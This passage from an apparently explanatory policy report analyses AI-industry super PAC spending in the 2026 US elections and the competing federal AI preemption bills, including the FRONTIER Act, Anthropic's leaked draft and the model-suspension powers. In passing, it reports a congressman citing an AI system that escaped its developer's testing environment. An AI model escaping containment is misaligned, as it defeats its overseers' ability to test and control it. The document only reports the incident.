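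Leading the Future did about as well as Fairshake in similar races, though it should have done worse if that hostility had been decisive. It lost all three of its competitive general elections, and Fairshake lost three of four. Leading the Future did somewhat better than Fairshake in competitive primaries, but with so few races the difference could easily be chance, and it may have picked stronger candidates.

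Crypto money also became a liability for candidates, even though the public had little interest in crypto itself. Lang and Price reported that some progressive candidates in Democratic primaries successfully attacked their opponents' ties to the industry. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews similarly attacked Darline Graham over AI money. Voters can object to an industry funding a politician's campaign without having a view on stablecoins or safety rules for AI developers.

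Data centres are a better reason to expect a difference, because local people resent them and a candidate can promise to stop the next one. Crypto-backed Republicans in Ohio and Wisconsin lost without an AI super PAC among their main backers, which suggests that Graham could also have lost for other reasons.

But that comparison may understate the effect. Chow argued that anger over data centres helped Democrats generally. If so, it may also have hurt the Republicans crypto supported, and comparing their results with those of candidates the AI industry supported would not reveal that harm.

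### Opponents and divisions within the industry

Leading the Future also faced a well-funded rival, Public First, whose super PACs had spent $16.6 million on congressional races by late June, according to OpenSecrets figures reported by WYSU (2026). Fairshake had no comparable industry-funded opponent, yet it lost more races and far more money than Leading the Future.

Public First doesn't explain Leading the Future's losses well either. Bores lost even though his side spent much more. Of Leading the Future's three defeats in competitive general elections, only Laurie Buckhout's in North Carolina involved known spending by an AI safety group against its candidate. Public First probably matters more before an election, when legislators have to decide whether to risk an attack. Democrats who opposed the Clarity Act had no equivalent promise of help, although Brown's win may now offer similar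 reassurance.

The results also show the division within the AI industry. In Colorado, Manny Rutinel received $977,000 in primary support from Chris Larsen's super PAC, You Can Push Back, and went on to unseat Gabe Evans, the Republican whom Public First opposed. White doubted the other AI super PACs would consider Rutinel's victory a shared one. Because the industry's networks seek different outcomes, a single win rate for "the AI industry" does not make sense.

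Crypto's super PACs mostly worked towards the same policies, and in Nebraska two of the industry's networks supported Ricketts. This unity did not save Husted or the Clarity Act. A united industry may still have an advantage in Congress because legislators hear one set of demands, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic can each tell them that the other's proposals are bad for the country.

### Supporting Republicans in a Democratic year

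The swing to the Democrats is the simplest explanation for both networks' November losses. They supported the Republican in all seven of their competitive general elections, and the only one who won was Ricketts, who had no Democratic opponent.

Their spending also had a similar partisan balance.

| | Leading the Future | Fairshake |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting Republicans | 50% | 48% |
| Supporting Democrats | 28% | 20% |
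| Opposing Democrats | 22% | 23% |
| Opposing an independent | 0% | 9% |
| Opposing Republicans | 0% | 0% |

Neither network spent anything to oppose a Republican. This would have looked like a good strategy in 2024, but it left both networks very vulnerable in 2026.

Brown's two campaigns are the closest available test of whether money or the political climate mattered more. In 2024 Fairshake spent $40 million helping his opponent, and Brown lost while Trump carried Ohio. In 2026 it spent $56.6 million, and he won in a good year for Democrats. The comparison is imperfect because Brown faced a different Republican the second time and midterm turnout differs from presidential turnout. But it suggests that his 2024 defeat, Fairshake's most famous victory, owed at least as much to the political climate as to the money.

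## The federal AI standard in Congress during 2026

Congress had not passed a national AI standard by early December 2026, so Leading the Future had not achieved its main goal. The moratorium that the Senate rejected in 2025 contained no federal rules for AI developers, but a bill that three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in the House in July 2026 would impose heavier duties on the largest developers than California or New York did. It would also override far fewer state laws than the moratorium would have.

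| Proposal | Date in 2026 | State laws it would override | Furthest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House framework | 20 March | Laws regulating AI development, and others that impose "undue burdens" | Recommendations to Congress |
| Great American AI Act | 4 June | Laws on AI development, for three years | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act | 23 July | Laws on disclosure, audits and incident reports concerning catastrophic risk | Referred to two House committees |
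| Anthropic's draft | Leaked 16 October | Similar to the FRONTIER Act, plus state orders suspending a model | Shared with a few congressional offices |

### The White House framework

President Trump's December 2025 executive order led to the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a short list of recommendations rather than a bill. The framework recommended barring states from regulating AI development, penalising developers when someone else used their models to break the law, or unduly burdening the use of AI for activities that are legal without it.

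Congress would override California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, because both regulate AI development, and little would replace them. The White House asked Congress to rely on existing agencies and industry-led standards rather than create a new AI regulator. Its closest recommendation on catastrophic risk was that national security agencies have the technical skill to understand frontier models and plan for any concerns. For frontier developers, the outcome would have been much like the 2025 moratorium.

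States could still decide where companies build data centres, set rules for their own use of AI and enforce general laws against fraud. Congress would require AI services likely to attract children to check users' ages and reduce the risks of self-harm and sexual exploitation.

The exception for state child safety laws covers only "generally applicable" ones. A ban on child sexual abuse material qualifies, since it applies whether or not someone used AI to make the material. A law requiring parental consent for chatbot accounts, like the one Governor DeSantis wanted in Florida, applies only to AI and might not qualify. Trump had promised in his order to spare child safety laws, without that condition.

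Republicans agreed more on having a national standard than on what to put in it. Two days before the White House published its framework, Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium, released a draft bill called the Trump America AI Act. The law firm Alston & Bird found that the draft generally matched the White House's priorities but differed on copyright and developers' liability. The draft would also repeal Section 230, the law that protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. A summary by the law firm Steptoe, *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework*, presents the draft as an alternative to the framework.

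### What the states did

Trump's order threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of broadband funding. California had the most to lose because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

Colorado, the only state Trump named in the order, became the test case in court, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*. The order may have helped persuade the legislature to replace the state's law in May, although the governor had wanted a federal moratorium well before the order.

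Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported in late November that the privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt to override state AI laws since the order. EPIC argues that no president or federal agency can erase these laws, which is true unless Congress has authorised an agency to do so.

The threat of lawsuits and lost funding did not stop states from passing AI laws. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that six months after the order, they were "increasingly doing just that". New York completed its amendments to the RAISE Act in March, and by July Illinois had its own frontier AI law, SB 315. Florida passed only its law on data centres' utility costs. Some legislators may still have weakened or dropped bills because of the order or direct White House pressure, such as that on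 Doug Fiefia in Utah.

### The Great American AI Act

Anthropic's April announcement of its Mythos model, which had an unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks, changed the debate in Washington. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" among Trump's officials, who had spent months dismissing AI's national security risks. At the start of June, Trump signed a new order establishing voluntary reviews of frontier models by federal agencies, Mollenkamp reported for Roll Call.

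On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, the leading developers would have faced audits twice a year. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that penalties could reach $1 million a day and that the draft borrowed many of its definitions from the state laws it would override.

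Many state laws would have remained in force under the draft. DLA Piper's *US Federal* explains that the draft exempted generally applicable laws and did not cover models after their release, so states could still have regulated companion chatbots.

House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called it the best chance yet for significant federal action but reported objections from groups representing industry, civil society and labour.

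Bullock, who works at the legal research group LawAI, thought it was the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but still worse than nothing because it would override too many state laws. That month, Anthropic similarly urged Congress not to block state AI rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

### The FRONTIER Act

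Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the draft's provisions on catastrophic risk as a separate bill on 23 July. The bill places developers in three tiers, and developers in each tier must also meet the duties of any lower tiers.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks, and report serious safety incidents |
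| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, undergo a yearly audit and report catastrophic risks, even from models used only internally |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending in three years | Give a federally licensed evaluator continuous access to assess its safety measures |

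The tiers would cover some companies that are exempt from the main duties in California and New York. A company that earns $60 million and spends $3 billion on AI over three years would be a large developer under the FRONTIER Act. Under SB 53 it has only the lighter duties, because the large-developer duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue. However, a frontier developer that earns $600 million a year but has spent less than $1 billion on AI in three years would have fewer duties than it does now.

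The federal bill would allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation for each day the violation continues. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation regardless of how long it lasts, so a 30-day violation could cost a developer 30 times as much under the federal bill.

The commerce secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and courts generally could not review it until the secretary issued a final order. The final order would last up to 90 days, and the secretary could renew it after making a new finding. Violating either order could cost $10 million a day, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Neither California's law nor the final version of New York's includes such a power.

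In exchange, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. Trahan's office says the clause targets SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. A state might argue that a duty already in its law is not "new." But under the bill, states may not "adopt or enforce" such laws, which suggests that the sponsors meant to cover existing ones.

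*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, lists many exceptions. States could still protect children with laws written specifically for AI, including rules on age checks and parental controls. They could also regulate businesses that use AI, apply general laws to developers and set rules for government use of AI. State attorneys general could request developers' safety reports and sue companies that broke the federal rules, although a case brought by the US attorney general would take priority.

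The bill apparently also leaves states free to ban the release of dangerous models. Such a ban is not a rule about disclosure, audits or incident reports, so the preemption clause does not seem to cover it. If so, New York could restore the ban that Governor Hochul removed from the RAISE Act. But a state could not require developers to get an outside evaluator's approval before releasing a model.

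Another section would override state law by making licensed evaluators immune from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed, except in cases of wilful misconduct. The immunity might encourage more firms to become evaluators, but it would also give them less reason to be careful.

The FRONTIER Act blocks a narrower range of state laws than the June draft would have, and its block has no end date, while the draft's would have lasted three years. For example, the act would not block Colorado's original rules on discrimination. Such a law would help OpenAI and other frontier developers much more than the start-ups that Andreessen Horowitz funds, because the start-ups' main complaint is about broad state laws like Colorado's.

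*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, includes the sponsors' different reasons for supporting the bill. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited an AI system that had escaped its developer's testing environment that week. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, liked that the bill spared start-ups. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called it "not perfect" but thought it could become law.

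The House referred the bill to its energy and science committees the day it was introduced. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action by early September. In the Senate, the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were close to proposing their own bill on the risks of advanced AI. Disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to a Punchbowl report carried by Newsquawk (2026).

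### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for frontier AI, but not those on child safety or civil rights, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic's support for the override was surprising because the company funds Public First, Leading the Future's main opponent.

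The draft's preemption was broader than the FRONTIER Act's in one important respect. Hashim (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI thought the draft would probably make it harder to block a dangerous model than it is under existing law.

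The draft would give the federal government limited power to intervene. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that a model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk. The draft would require the court to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model available. The FRONTIER Act would let the government suspend a model before having to defend the decision.

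Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the Commerce Department could not set standards for them. Bullock warned that evaluators would compete to offer companies the cheapest and least demanding checks. The draft would also block state laws, so only Congress could strengthen the rules if they proved too weak. Hashim, however, found that the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including its provisions on companies' security and on AI systems that automate AI research.

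Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded that Congress should override state safety laws only if it passed a very strong federal standard, and that any preemption should be "scalpel-like". He acknowledged that the draft's wording was "not precise enough" and said Anthropic would revise it to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models. He said Anthropic had included preemption because some members of Congress were reluctant to support any AI law that did not limit regulation somewhere.

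The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the draft fell well short of the "very strong" standard Cimino had described. Cimino defended the court's role as a protection against abuse of a substantial power. Mowshowitz took that danger seriously but thought a government facing an irreversible catastrophe had to be able to act before going to court.

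By early December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had gone further than Cimino. He conceded that the preemption clause was too broad and that Anthropic should not have presented the text as a complete bill. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) reports that he now wanted federal rules to serve mainly as a floor, which states could exceed. Developers could then still face stricter rules in some states, which is close to the opposite of what Leading the Future wants.

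### The lawmakers the network supported

None of the six original sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan bill that would create a national AI standard, was among the candidates Leading the Future spent the most to help. Julia Letlow, Ritchie Torres and Joseph Morelle were among those candidates and sat in the House, but they did not join the bill when Obernolte introduced it. The network may still have influenced the bill by making a national standard seem more urgent, but the list of sponsors is not evidence that it did.

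Voting records also show little about who supports preemption. Many of the network's candidates, including Chris Gober, Melissa Bean and Ben McAdams, were not in Congress in 2026 and will cast their first votes on AI in 2027. The 2025 votes don't separate supporters from opponents, because the Senate's was 99–1 and the House's was on a whole budget.

Committees also decide many questions without recording how each member voted. According to House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*, the committee used voice votes to approve Obernolte's rewrite of the AI Security and Innovation Act and to accept an amendment from Valerie Foushee, a Democrat whom Public First had supported.

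Better records alone would not show that the network's money changed anyone's mind. Suppose 50 of 100 candidates already favour a national standard, and a super PAC uses a questionnaire to find 40 of them and supports them. If nobody changes position and all 100 later vote, the standard will get 100% of the votes from the supported group and about 17% from everyone else. The gap would look like strong evidence of influence even though the super PAC changed no votes.

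The network's nonprofit sent candidates a questionnaire, so this kind of selection is likely. A better test would take candidates who gave the same answers before the election and compare the later votes of those who received help with the votes of those who didn't. This test would still miss the money's effect on who wins the seat. The network's support doesn't guarantee agreement, as Byron Donalds's public doubts about federal preemption show.

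### The next Congress

Republicans control both chambers until January, so the weeks after the election are their last chance to pass preemption while they set the agenda. They could try again to attach it to the annual defence bill, but would still need Democratic votes in the Senate. Democrats have little reason to accept a weak bill in December when they can write their own a month later. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported that federal AI legislation had "largely stalled" by 30 November.

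The FRONTIER Act will expire if Congress does not pass it by early January. Its sponsors can reintroduce it, but Democrats will then chair the committees that decide whether it advances. House Democrats quickly rejected the June draft, so those chairs may want to remove the preemption clause or ask for much more in return for keeping it.

Other proposals have also made the FRONTIER Act look more moderate. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligent AI, according to *Reason*. Amodei has called for mandatory testing, evaluators with the same access as employees, and waiting periods to slow AI systems that help build their successors.

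Democrats need Republican votes to end a Senate filibuster, and Trump can veto any bill that passes. Stanton expected a "potentially chilly response" from the White House. Trump wants to override state AI laws and Democrats want stronger federal rules, so each has something to offer the other. Smith (2026) argues in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the election will not end the patchwork of state laws but could still bring a federal standard.

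If Congress fails to agree on a federal standard, state AI laws remain in place, and states can keep adding their own rules during the negotiations. Opponents of Leading the Future can therefore keep much of what they have by blocking the new federal law that the super PAC needs.
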